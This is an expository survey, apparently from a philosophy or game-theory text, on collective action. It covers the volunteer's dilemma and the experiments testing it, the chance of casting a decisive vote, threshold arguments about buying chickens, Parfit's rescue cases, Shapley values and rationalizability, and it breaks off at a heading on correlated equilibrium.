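### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled a group in which one person's help is enough for all. Each of *N* agents decides whether to volunteer, and volunteering lowers an agent's own payoff by *K*. Every agent receives a benefit *U*, larger than *K*, if at least one volunteers, and nothing otherwise. This is version A with attempts that never fail.

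A volunteer gets *U* − *K* whatever the others do, while an agent who abstains gets *U* unless all the others abstain too. An agent should therefore volunteer if the probability that nobody else will is greater than *K*/*U*.

The game has *N* equilibria in which exactly one agent volunteers, but agents who cannot communicate have no obvious way to settle on one of them. It also has one equilibrium in which they all behave alike, each abstaining with the same probability *x*. They must then be indifferent, since if volunteering were strictly better they would all do it, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. The probability that the other *N* − 1 agents all abstain must therefore equal *K*/*U*:

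x^(N − 1) = K/U, so x = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

The probability that nobody volunteers is

x^N = (K/U)^(N/(N − 1))

At *K*/*U* = 0.3, this gives:

| Group size | Each agent volunteers | Nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

In a larger group, each agent volunteers so much less often that the group fails more often, despite having more potential volunteers. An agent is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining only if the chance that all the others abstain is 0.3, whatever the group size. The chance that everyone abstains is 0.3 times her own probability of abstaining, which rises towards 1 as the group grows. Each agent's expected payoff is *U* − *K*, and Diekmann pointed out that she could get as much by volunteering for certain. She would also get this payoff if she were alone, so the other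 potential volunteers do not raise her expected payoff in this equilibrium.

When costs differ, the player with the higher cost volunteers more often in the equilibrium where both players randomize. Suppose volunteering costs Ana 0.2 of the benefit and Ben 0.6. Ben is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining only if Ana abstains with probability 0.6, and Ana is indifferent only if Ben abstains with probability 0.2. So Ben volunteers 80% of the time and Ana 40%. Ben's 80% is the probability that keeps Ana indifferent, and his own payoffs give him no reason to choose it over any other. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, extends this result to larger groups, but it also reports that players with lower costs volunteered more often in two earlier laboratory experiments.

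Predictions are more plausible when costs are private, meaning that each agent knows only her own. She then volunteers if her cost is below a cutoff, and nobody needs to randomise. Suppose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *U*. The cutoff, as a share *t* of *U*, must equal the chance that nobody else volunteers, so *t* = (1 − *t*)^(*N* − 1). In a group of two, *t* is 0.5 and nobody volunteers with probability 0.25. In a group of ten, *t* is about 0.18 and that probability falls to about 0.14, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) show in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that, with private costs, the chance of success can rise with group size over some ranges and fall over others, but average welfare always increases with group size.

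### What people do in laboratory groups

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested the predictions about group size. Their subjects played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. As predicted, they volunteered less often in larger groups. But the share of groups without a volunteer fell as group size increased, whereas in equilibrium it should rise. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this pattern is typical of such experiments.

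The two findings are compatible because each person's chance of volunteering can fall too slowly to offset the extra people. If that chance were 1/2 in pairs and 1/4 in groups of ten, 25% of pairs would have no volunteer, compared with about 6% of the larger groups. One explanation is that people choose with some randomness. Holt notes in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* that this randomness raises a large group's chance of having a volunteer.

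*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) used much larger groups. The 648 subjects, in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, each made one decision. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. The table compares the share who volunteered with the equilibrium probability.

| Group size | Cost 5: observed | Cost 5: equilibrium | Cost 8: observed | Cost 8: equilibrium |
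|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29.3% | 20% | 10.6% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.8% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The equilibrium prediction is accurate only for groups of three at the lower cost. In larger groups, about one person in five volunteered, and this rate did not decline steadily as the groups grew. The higher cost made a significant difference only in groups of three. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had a volunteer, whereas in equilibrium a group of 15 would have a 52% chance of having one at the lower cost and a 21% chance at the higher. Each of the two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, but with about a fifth of members volunteering, a group that large would have been very unlikely to have no volunteer.

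Most of these volunteers lost money by volunteering. In the groups of 15 with a cost of 5 euros, the chance that none of the other 14 would volunteer was about 0.8¹⁴, or 4%. Volunteering therefore increased a subject's expected benefit by about 0.44 euros and cost her 5. In a questionnaire afterwards, volunteers said they were motivated more by securing their own earnings than by making everyone better off, which suggests that many underestimated how likely the others were to volunteer. Their groups benefited, with members earning 9 euros on average, compared with 5 in equilibrium.

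The subjects also had no chance to learn. Kopányi-Peuker suggests that with repetition they might have moved towards the equilibrium, or settled into a pattern where a few people always volunteer. Repetition may be why the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, which ran for 20 rounds, found a clearer effect of group size on individual behaviour.

### A field experiment at work

A field experiment on an online labour market found no effect of group size on workers' willingness to volunteer. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) reported results for almost 2,800 workers in eight treatments. The journal version, *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), leaves out the treatments with uncertain team sizes and covers 2,142 workers.

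The workers, who thought they were doing an ordinary job, each received 0.90 euros to rate 30 online comments for sentiment and hate speech, which took about 14 minutes on average. They could then volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone on the team received another 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and a replication with 2,733 participants found nearly the same rates.

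The workers did respond to incentives. When only those who did the extra work received the bonus, 68% agreed to do it, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. People who will do the task without a bonus face no dilemma, and if the teams contained the same share of them, they account for about half of the teams' volunteers.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked workers how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer. In teams of three, the average answer was 61% and the true figure was 76%. In teams of 30 and 300, the average answers were 70% and 71%, although a volunteer was practically certain. A worker who thinks the probability is 70% expects her own volunteering to raise her chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, which is worth 27 cents. With correct beliefs about the larger teams, it would be worth almost nothing. Because the average belief was nearly the same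 for both of these team sizes, workers had little reason to behave differently in them.

Beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, however. A worker who is more confident that someone else will volunteer should be less willing to do so herself, but each additional percentage point of confidence went with a 0.5-point higher probability of volunteering. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers did not want to seem selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they thought others were helping. Alternatively, people inclined to volunteer may expect others to be like them. The experiment did not assign beliefs at random, so it can't separate the two explanations.

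In a follow-up with 338 subjects, team size did matter when the experimenters said that nobody would use the extra ratings. In that case, 72% volunteered in groups of 3 and 55% in groups of 30. When subjects knew that the ratings would be used for research, the rates were 73% and 64%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People may pay less attention to whether their help is needed when they care about the work itself.

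Some people would rather help than have someone else do it. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave 10 dollars to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum, and the member left out would then receive 10 dollars minus that sum. Only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible moment, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who pays. The share was lowest when helping cost 4 dollars and was anonymous, and highest when it cost 1 dollar and the experimenters named the donor. Even at 15%, a group of 20 would include at least one such person about 96% of the time, but a task that needs almost everyone to help could still fail.

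### When volunteers reduce each other's costs

The cost to each of these volunteers was the same however many others joined. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) studies tasks where each volunteer's cost falls as more volunteer, as when several navies patrol against pirates and each can cover a smaller area. The benefit is 1, and each of *k* volunteers bears a cost of *c^k*, where *c* is less than 1. At *c* = 0.3, the cost is 0.3 for a lone volunteer, 0.09 for each of two and 0.027 for each of three.

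An agent's gain from volunteering is then 0.7 if nobody else does, −0.09 if one other person does and −0.027 if two do. The gain falls at first because one volunteer is enough, then rises because each further volunteer lowers the cost of joining. It stays negative, so an agent who is certain that someone else will volunteer should still abstain. But if she is uncertain, she risks losing less by volunteering unnecessarily than she would at a fixed cost, so she volunteers more often in equilibrium. In a group of ten with *c* = 0.3, the chance that nobody volunteers is about 0.02, compared with 0.26 when the cost is fixed at 0.3.

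If *c* is low enough, larger groups are also more likely to succeed. At *c* = 0.1, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from about 1 in 8,000 in a group of two to about 1 in 850,000 in a group of ten, even though each agent volunteers less often. When *c* is high, larger groups fail more often, as in Diekmann's model. Amir and colleagues also found that the equilibrium in which everyone randomises can be better for the group than having exactly one volunteer. This is impossible with a fixed cost, because every volunteer after the first adds cost without benefit. But when each volunteer's cost falls this quickly as others join, the total cost to several volunteers can be lower than the cost to one alone.

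## The chance of making the difference in a large group

Suppose a petition needs *k* signatures, and *n* people besides Ana could sign. If at least *k* of them sign, the petition succeeds without her. If fewer than *k* − 1 sign, it fails even with her signature. Her act is decisive, meaning that the collective result would be different without it, only if exactly *k* − 1 others sign. If success is worth *B* to her and signing costs her *c*, her expected gain from signing is

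B × P(exactly k − 1 others sign) − c

If each of the others signs with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the probability that Ana is decisive is

C(n, k − 1) p^(k − 1) (1 − p)^(n − k + 1)

Here *C(n, k − 1)* is the number of groups of *k* − 1 people among the *n* others. The rest of the formula is the chance that everyone in one such group signs and everyone outside it refuses. In the volunteer's dilemma, *k* is 1 and the formula becomes (1 − *p*)^*n*. If everyone must sign, it becomes *p*^*n*.

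For values of *k* in between, Ana's chance of being decisive rises and then falls as *p* increases. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024) show in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* that it has a single peak, at *p* = (*k* − 1)/*n*. Suppose a petition needs five signatures from among Ana and nine others, success is worth 10 to her, and signing costs her 1. Her chance of being decisive is 0.007 if *p* is 0.1, 0.26 if *p* is 4/9 and 0.0008 if *p* is 0.9. She should sign only if *p* is between about 0.23 and 0.67. Below that range the petition will probably fail even if she signs, and above it the petition will probably succeed without her.

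People may judge their chance of making the difference by what happened last time. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) ran eight rounds of games of this kind in groups of four, with new groups each round. Subjects whose contribution had been decisive in one round were more likely to contribute in the next, even though they were playing with different people.

### An election with 10,000 other voters

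Suppose 10,000 people will vote on a motion, and Ana can add a vote in favour. The motion passes if more people vote for it than against it, so her vote is decisive only if the others split 5,000 to 5,000. If each of them independently votes for the motion with probability 0.5, the chance of a tie is about 0.008, or 1 in 125. The chance is this high because the number of votes in favour has a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of only 50, so most of the probability is concentrated on totals close to 5,000.

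If *p* is 0.45, the expected number of votes in favour is 4,500, and a tie is ten standard deviations away. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.45 multiplies the chance of a tie by 0.99^5000, reducing it to about 10^−24.

In practice Ana doesn't know *p*. If she thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then every total from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1/10,001. The totals are equally likely because each vote can be modelled as a random draw between 0 and 1, with the voter supporting the motion if the draw is below *p*. The total is then the number of draws below *p*. Since *p* is drawn at random from the same range, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places when it and the 10,000 draws are ranked by size.

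| Ana's belief about *p* | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 1 in 125 |
| Certainly 0.45 | about 10^−24 |
| Bell-shaped around 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.03 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 in 10,001 |

The second and third rows have the same best estimate of *p*, but a small amount of uncertainty about *p* raises the chance of a tie by a factor of about 10^20. Random differences between individual voters mostly cancel in a large electorate. With 10,000 voters, they move the share in favour by only about half a percentage point. A factor common to all the voters, such as a late scandal or an error in the polls, moves everyone's *p* together, and adding more voters does not cancel its effect. Ana rules out every such factor when she treats *p* as certain.

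The common factor also determines how Ana's chance of being decisive changes with the size of the electorate. When she is unsure of *p* by several percentage points, doubling the number of voters halves her chance. If she were certain that *p* was 0.5, doubling would reduce the chance by only about 30%, and if she were certain that it was 0.45, the chance would fall from about 10^−24 to about 10^−46. These figures assume act independence, which would fail if Ana took her own vote as evidence of how similar people vote. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* explores that possibility.

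### Estimates for real elections

In a US presidential election, each state's voters choose members of an electoral college, so a vote is decisive only if the state is tied and its result decides the election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary for a win by the chance that, if so, its vote would be tied. Using polls from a week before the 2008 election, they estimated that a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, compared with an average of 1 in 60 million across the country. A similar calculation just before the 2016 election gave about 1 in a million for New Hampshire and Colorado.

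Some philosophers have used far smaller probabilities. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, discusses an example by Jason Brennan with 122 million voters, each of whom has a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory is worth 33 billion dollars to the public. A vote for her has an expected value of less than 10^−2649 dollars. If each voter's chance of supporting her is 50% instead, the expected value is more than a million dollars. Barnett objects that Brennan's model makes an upset practically impossible, although a candidate who leads the polls by one percentage point can easily lose.

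Toby Ord's *Casting the decisive vote* gives a minimum for the chance of a tie that needs little information. Ord assumes that the probability distribution over a candidate's share of the vote has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark then has no peak in it, so probabilities on that side rise, or at least don't fall, towards the middle. That side has a total probability of at least *u*, the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about *n*/2 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as the average of these results, so its probability is at least

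2u/n

If there are 10,000 other voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, Ana's chance of being decisive is at least 1 in 50,000. Barnett derives a minimum five times as high by also assuming that at least half of all upsets are by less than ten percentage points. He supports this assumption with US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, in which 11 of the 12 polling leaders who lost did so by less than ten points.

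The assumption of a single peak can fail. In Barnett's example, two polls put a candidate on 55% and 45%, and the voter suspects that exactly one of them is fraudulent. Results near 50% may then be less likely than results on either side. Such beliefs are unusual before an election, though, and history also counts against tiny estimates of the chance that one vote makes the difference. Ord mentions that control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria came down to a single vote in 1985, in an election with about 2.5 million voters.

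Whether a small chance justifies voting depends on whose benefits Ana counts. If she counts only her own, a 1 in 10,001 chance justifies voting only if the motion is worth more to her than 10,001 times her cost of voting. If she counts everyone's benefits equally, the total at stake grows with the population about as fast as her chance of being decisive shrinks. She should then vote if the average benefit exceeds her cost. Barnett requires the average benefit to exceed twice her cost, because he assumes a coin toss settles a tie. Her vote then turns an even chance of winning into a certain win, which is worth half as much as turning a defeat into a win.

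Barnett estimates that a president who spent federal revenue 5% more efficiently would be worth about $500 to each citizen, which is far more than most people lose by voting. But the expected value of a vote depends on where the voter lives. Ord points out that a Californian is doubly unlikely to decide a presidential election. The state is unlikely to be close, and if it were, the Republicans would probably have won so much of the rest of the country that California's result would not matter.

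### Chickens ordered by the crate

Votes in an election count toward a single threshold, but many other acts add to a total that crosses one threshold after another. In *Do I Make a Difference*, Kagan (2011) considers a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after selling another 25.

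If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have done the same if any one of them had stayed away. If 75 people buy one, he orders three crates, and any one of the 75 could have reduced the order to two. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A shopper with no special information about the total should give this a probability of 1/25, so the expected effect of her purchase is

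1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of a purchase. If the butcher ordered 100 chickens after every 100 sales, a purchase would be a quarter as likely to trigger an order four times as large.

This calculation is much less sensitive to the shopper's belief than the election calculation is to the voter's. Suppose she knows that each of 1,000 other customers will buy a chicken with probability 0.5. Sales then have a standard deviation of about 16, and the chance that her purchase completes a crate is within a tenth of a percent of 1/25. The same is true if the probability is 0.45, because the thresholds are so close together that the expected total can't be far from a threshold. Kagan accepts that exact knowledge changes the answer. If the shopper learns that exactly 66 others will buy a chicken, her own purchase has no effect on the order.

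### The objection from slack

Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people can often tell they are far from a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the rest as fuel. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. A purchase would add one T-shirt in expectation only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000.

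The actual chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. A customer who is less sure of the curve could allow a 1% chance of a sudden fashion that makes sales equally likely to be anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000. Her chance of being decisive rises to about 1 in 2 million, but the expected effect of her purchase is still only 0.0025 T-shirts.

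Budolfson thinks meat production is similar, because every stage of the supply chain has some slack. For example, shops sell expired meat to makers of dog food, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to, regardless of small changes in price. He argues that even a little slack, if it is reliable, makes each stage almost certain to absorb the effect of a single purchase.

Julia Nefsky raised a related objection in 2011, quoted in *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022). Kagan's calculation ends with the butcher's order, but the chickens suffer on the farm. Nefsky thinks a farm most likely produces as much as its space and resources allow. If one butcher orders fewer chickens, the distributor may just look for another client.

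Hedden answers in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that slack moves the thresholds further apart but does not remove them. A purchase becomes less likely to have an effect, but any effect it has is larger. Even if ranchers ignore small price changes this year, lower profits may leave them with less money for cattle next year or discourage others from entering the business. Hedden also notes that a purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is less than one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an expected effect of just over 0.01 chickens is enough on Kagan's assumptions.

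Hedden agrees with Budolfson about Richard's T-shirts, because the customer knows both the usual sales and the threshold. He denies that shoppers know anything comparable about chicken. But he concedes that a shopper who knew neither number could still ignore her effect on production if she had reason to think they were far apart. A customer might know, for instance, that Richard chooses his print run so that sales never approach a threshold.

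Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The total effect is the sum of the effects of each purchase, so the average purchase adds about 0.76 chickens. A million purchases spread across the country over a week would mean fewer than three more per supermarket. It would be odd if the first of these had almost no expected effect and the later ones had large effects.

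Their second argument allows production to respond in jumps. Suppose a well-informed shopper is 95% confident that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in a year. This range is narrow in percentage terms but 40 million chickens wide, so she can't tell whether her purchase comes just before a jump or long after one. On these figures, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that a single purchase adds at least 0.68 chickens in expectation. The argument requires the total number of chickens people eat to be independent of where the jumps are.

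The estimate of 760,000 also answers the point about many stages of slack. If only one purchase in a hundred had any effect that reached the farm, a million purchases would have only a hundredth of their full effect, and the estimate rules this out. Slack also does not always weaken the effect. A shop that orders its expected sales plus 1,000 spare chickens wastes a lot of meat, but its order changes with sales exactly as it would without the spares.

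Kagan's conclusion therefore follows if the agent's belief about the total is spread evenly over a range much wider than the gaps between thresholds, and if production rises roughly in step with sales across that range. Budolfson's conclusion follows if the agent can be confident that the total will fall well inside a gap. For a national market in chicken, Isaacs and colleagues have the stronger case, because observed production responds to demand and nobody can predict sales precisely enough to know whether the total will fall inside a gap. A customer of one small producer with a fixed monthly order may be in the position Budolfson describes. A voter in a safe state may be too, and Hedden accepts that she can learn this from polls.

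### The trapped miners

So far the others' choices have not depended on Ana's. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book that inspired Kagan's paper, contains a case in which they do. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and saving them takes four rescuers. Three people are already going, and Ana could be the fourth. A fifth person will go if she does not. Ana could instead go elsewhere and save ten people by herself.

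Ana can join three others in saving a hundred miners, or she can save ten people elsewhere. If she joins the rescue, her equal share is 25 lives, so by that measure she should go to the mine. But the miners will survive whether she goes or not, and the ten will die if she does, so she should save the ten.

If Ana is not certain that the fifth person would take her place, she needs to estimate the probability *r* that they would. Her joining then adds 100 × (1 − *r*) lives in expectation, so she should join only if *r* is below 0.9. She could treat Ben's choice as fixed in their project, but she would be wrong to treat the fifth person's choice that way. If this person stayed behind whatever Ana did, her joining would save all hundred miners, but this person stays behind only if she joins.

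Replacement can also be partial. Isaacs and colleagues explain that extra demand for chicken raises the price, so other shoppers buy less. This is one reason a million extra purchases lead to fewer than a million extra chickens. If Ana doesn't buy a chicken, someone else may eventually eat part of what she gave up.

In a replacement case, someone acts because Ana does not. A result is overdetermined if more people act than it requires, as when all five rescuers go to the mine. Any one of them could then leave without anyone dying as a result, even if nobody else changed plans. Kagan uses a similar example against equal shares. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each has a share of five lives. Each could then justify staying, although she could have left to save someone else and the other four would still have saved the 25. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural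 injustice* argues more generally that in some cases each act makes no difference, even if no act is too small to have an expected effect.

### Dividing the credit

The effects of individual acts often do not add up to the group's result. Suppose it takes four rescuers to save a hundred people. If exactly four go and nobody would replace one who stayed away, each saves a hundred lives compared with staying away, for a total of 400. If five go, each saves none by this measure, because the other four would be enough. Dividing the credit for the hundred lives therefore requires another method.

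Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among the members of a group in 1953. If the members arrive one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the amount her arrival adds, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Suppose there are five rescuers, including Ana, and four are needed to save a hundred lives. Only the fourth to arrive adds anything, and she adds all hundred lives. Ana is fourth in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so her Shapley value is 100 × 24/120 = 20. The five rescuers' values always add up to the hundred lives.

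Shapley values are equal here because the rescuers are interchangeable. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are independently looking for a document, and only one of them needs to find it. Ana finds it with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.5. Ana adds 0.9 to the chance of success if she arrives first and 0.45 if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is the average, 0.675. Ben adds 0.5 if he arrives first and 0.05 if he arrives second, so his is 0.275. The two values sum to 0.95, the chance that at least one of them finds the document.

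This may be a fair way to divide a reward, but Ben shouldn't use it to decide whether to search. If success is worth 10 to him and searching is a loss of 1, his credit of 2.75 exceeds that loss. But if Ana is certain to search, he adds only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so he should stay at home. The average includes the order in which he arrives first, which he knows is not his situation. Crediting Ana with 20 lives at the mine has the same defect, because that figure exceeds the ten she could save elsewhere even when someone is certain to replace her at the mine.

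An agent's Shapley value equals her expected addition if she believes that the others will each act with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ana believes this about the other four rescuers, the chance that exactly three of them go is 1/5, and her expected addition is 20 lives. The election with 10,000 other voters gave 1/10,001 for the same reason, and this is also each voter's Shapley value. An agent who knows more about the others should use that knowledge instead of this belief.

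### When no single agent makes a difference

Suppose all five rescuers are at the mine, and each could leave to save a different group of ten people. If one leaves, the lift still works and ten more people survive. If two leave, they save twenty people, but the hundred miners die. With all five there, no single rescuer's presence affects whether the miners survive, but the presence of any two together does.

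Ana's presence is decisive only if exactly one of the other four leaves. If each leaves independently with probability *x*, the chance of this is 4*x*(1 − *x*)³. Staying therefore saves an expected 400*x*(1 − *x*)³ lives, while leaving saves ten. She should leave if *x* is below about 0.03, because the others will probably succeed without her, or above about 0.67, because the rescue will probably fail even if she stays. Between these values, she should stay.

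A group can also be stuck at a bad result. If a petition needs two or more signatures and nobody else will sign, Ana's signature achieves nothing. Nobody signing is then a Nash equilibrium, even if everyone wants the petition to succeed. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that it is not a flaw in a theory to imply that someone should not bother to act when she cannot help. The puzzle is that the verdict on each person's choice does not match the verdict on what they do together. Some philosophers respond that the group itself has a duty to act differently. Kagan objects that a member is not the group, so it is unclear what she should do if the others will not go along.

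In other cases, each act seems too small to matter whatever the others do. Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so little that the victim can't feel the change, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. If no switch made a difference to the pain, nobody would have a reason based on expected value not to flip their switch.

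Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain, and with all of them on, he says he is. His answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can report. According to Hedden, Nefsky thinks this merely dismisses an old paradox about vague words, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Hedden argues instead that if every state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, so some switches must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which. This argument does not depend on when the victim would start to use the word "pain".

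The changes in harm from each of the thousand switches must add up to the total harm, *H*, so the average change is *H*/1000. This is the expected effect of one switch for someone who thinks each change is equally likely to be hers. She can't infer from the total alone that they are equally likely. If she knew that most of the harm came from the last hundred switches and that only 300 people would act, the expected effect of her switch could be much smaller.

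With infinitely many people, there may be no point at which one more person's act makes the difference. Hedden imagines that everyone goes to heaven if only finitely many people flip a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many do. One more flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. Each person therefore has no chance of being decisive, whatever she believes about the others, even though together they determine whether everyone goes to heaven or hell.

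## Deriving beliefs from the assumption that others are rational

In the examples so far, Ana already had a belief about what other people would do and only had to work out her best response. If she knows the others' payoffs, she may be able to derive part of that belief by assuming they are rational. How much she can derive depends on the game and on what she assumes the others believe.

### Ruling out acts in rounds

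Suppose Ana and Ben sell apples at neighbouring stalls. Each sets a price of 4, 5, 6 or 7 a bag without seeing the other's. Twenty customers each buy one bag from the cheaper stall, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each seller's payoff is their revenue. The table shows Ana's payoffs, and Ben's are the same with the names exchanged.

| Ana's price | Ben charges 7 | Ben charges 6 | Ben charges 5 | Ben charges 4 |
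|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Whatever Ben charges, Ana earns more by charging 4 than by charging 7, so 7 is not a best response to any belief about his price. Each of her other prices is a best response to at least one of Ben's prices. Her best response is 6 if Ben charges 7, 5 if he charges 6, and 4 if he charges 5 or 4.

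If Ana thinks Ben is rational, she can be sure he won't charge 7. With that column gone, 4 always beats 6. If she also thinks Ben takes her to be rational, she can be sure he has ruled out 6 for the same reason. Then 4 always beats 5 as well. Ana charges 4, and so does Ben if he reasons the same way. Each earns 40, although each would have earned 70 if both had charged 7.

Common belief in rationality means that all the players are rational, all believe that they all are, all believe that they all believe it, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which acts this assumption allows when the players also know the payoffs. Their procedure runs in rounds, each of which removes every act that is not a best response to any belief about the other players'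 remaining acts. The acts that survive every round are called rationalizable. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, notes that with finitely many acts the procedure stops after finitely many rounds and leaves each player at least one act.

A round of elimination can remove an act even if no other single act dominates it. Suppose one act yields 4 if Ben goes left and 0 if he goes right, a second yields 0 and 4, and a third always yields 1. The third act is never a best response, because under any belief about Ben, at least one of the first two has an expected value of 2 or more. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two also has an expected value of 2 whatever Ben does, so this mixture dominates the third act. In two-player games, the acts that are never best responses are exactly those that some act or mixture dominates.

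Bernheim doubts that people check their beliefs for consistency through enough levels to rely on the full argument. In the apple stall example, Ana doesn't need to be certain of any of it, because charging 4 is best as long as she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that Ben will charge 5 or less.

### Games where every act survives

In version A of the project, where one success is enough, common belief in rationality rules out neither working nor idling. Ana can work because she expects Ben to idle, which he would do if he expected her to work. She can also idle because she expects him to work, which he would do if he expected her to idle. Her probability that he works could be anything from 0 to 1. Both might idle, each confident that the other will work, without either being irrational.

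Hammond finds the same freedom in a game that von Neumann and Morgenstern took from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and Moriarty is following on a special train. Moriarty wants to get off where Holmes does, and Holmes wants to avoid him. Every pair of choices is rationalizable. The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both men randomise and Holmes escapes with probability 0.52. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past. Hammond suggests that Holmes may have raised his chance of escape above 0.52 by predicting that Moriarty would hurry to Dover.

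Some rationalizable choices look foolish. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two people each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 can never lose. But Ana could name 1,000 if she were sure that Ben would name 1,001, which he might do if he were sure that she would name 1,002, and so on. This chain of beliefs is consistent with both players being rational. But their certainty seems wrong, because naming 1,000 is a mistake if there is any chance that Ben will name 1,000 or less. Bernheim therefore also considers a stricter standard, under which each player must assign a small probability to every possible choice by the others.

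### Beliefs about several people at once

When Ana faces two or more people, she needs probabilities for their combinations of acts. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, give a three-player game in which the result depends on whether a player's beliefs about the others' acts may be correlated. In a version with named players, Ana and Ben each go north or south, and Cleo bets that Ana goes north, that Ana goes south, or that Ana and Ben go the same way. A correct bet on Ana's direction pays Cleo 1, and a correct bet that the two go the same way pays her 0.7. If Cleo bets that they go the same way, Ana and Ben get 2 each if they do and 0 otherwise. If she bets on Ana's direction, Ana and Ben each get 1 for going north and 0 for going south.

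Suppose Cleo thinks Ana and Ben will either both go north or both go south, with equal probability. A bet on Ana's direction is then worth 0.5 and a bet on a match is worth 0.7, so she bets on a match. If Ana and Ben expect this, going south can be a best response for each of them. All the acts in the game are rationalizable.

Now suppose Cleo must treat the two choices as independent. The chance of a match then can't exceed the chance of Ana's more likely direction. For example, if Ana goes north with probability 0.8, the chance of a match is at most 0.8, so betting on a match is worth at most 0.56, while betting on north is worth 0.8. Cleo therefore never bets on a match, so Ana and Ben both go north and Cleo bets on north. This leaves each player with only one rationalizable act.

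Bernheim required independence because players who choose separately can't affect each other's choices. But their choices can still be correlated in a third person's beliefs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) gives the example of an observer who knows that two players went to the same business school but doesn't know what the school teaches. She may think it likely that they will act alike without being able to guess what either will do. Brandenburger and Dekel consider independence appropriate for a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the experimenter controls what they observe. Elsewhere, independence is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from rationality alone.

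### A common prior and correlated equilibrium

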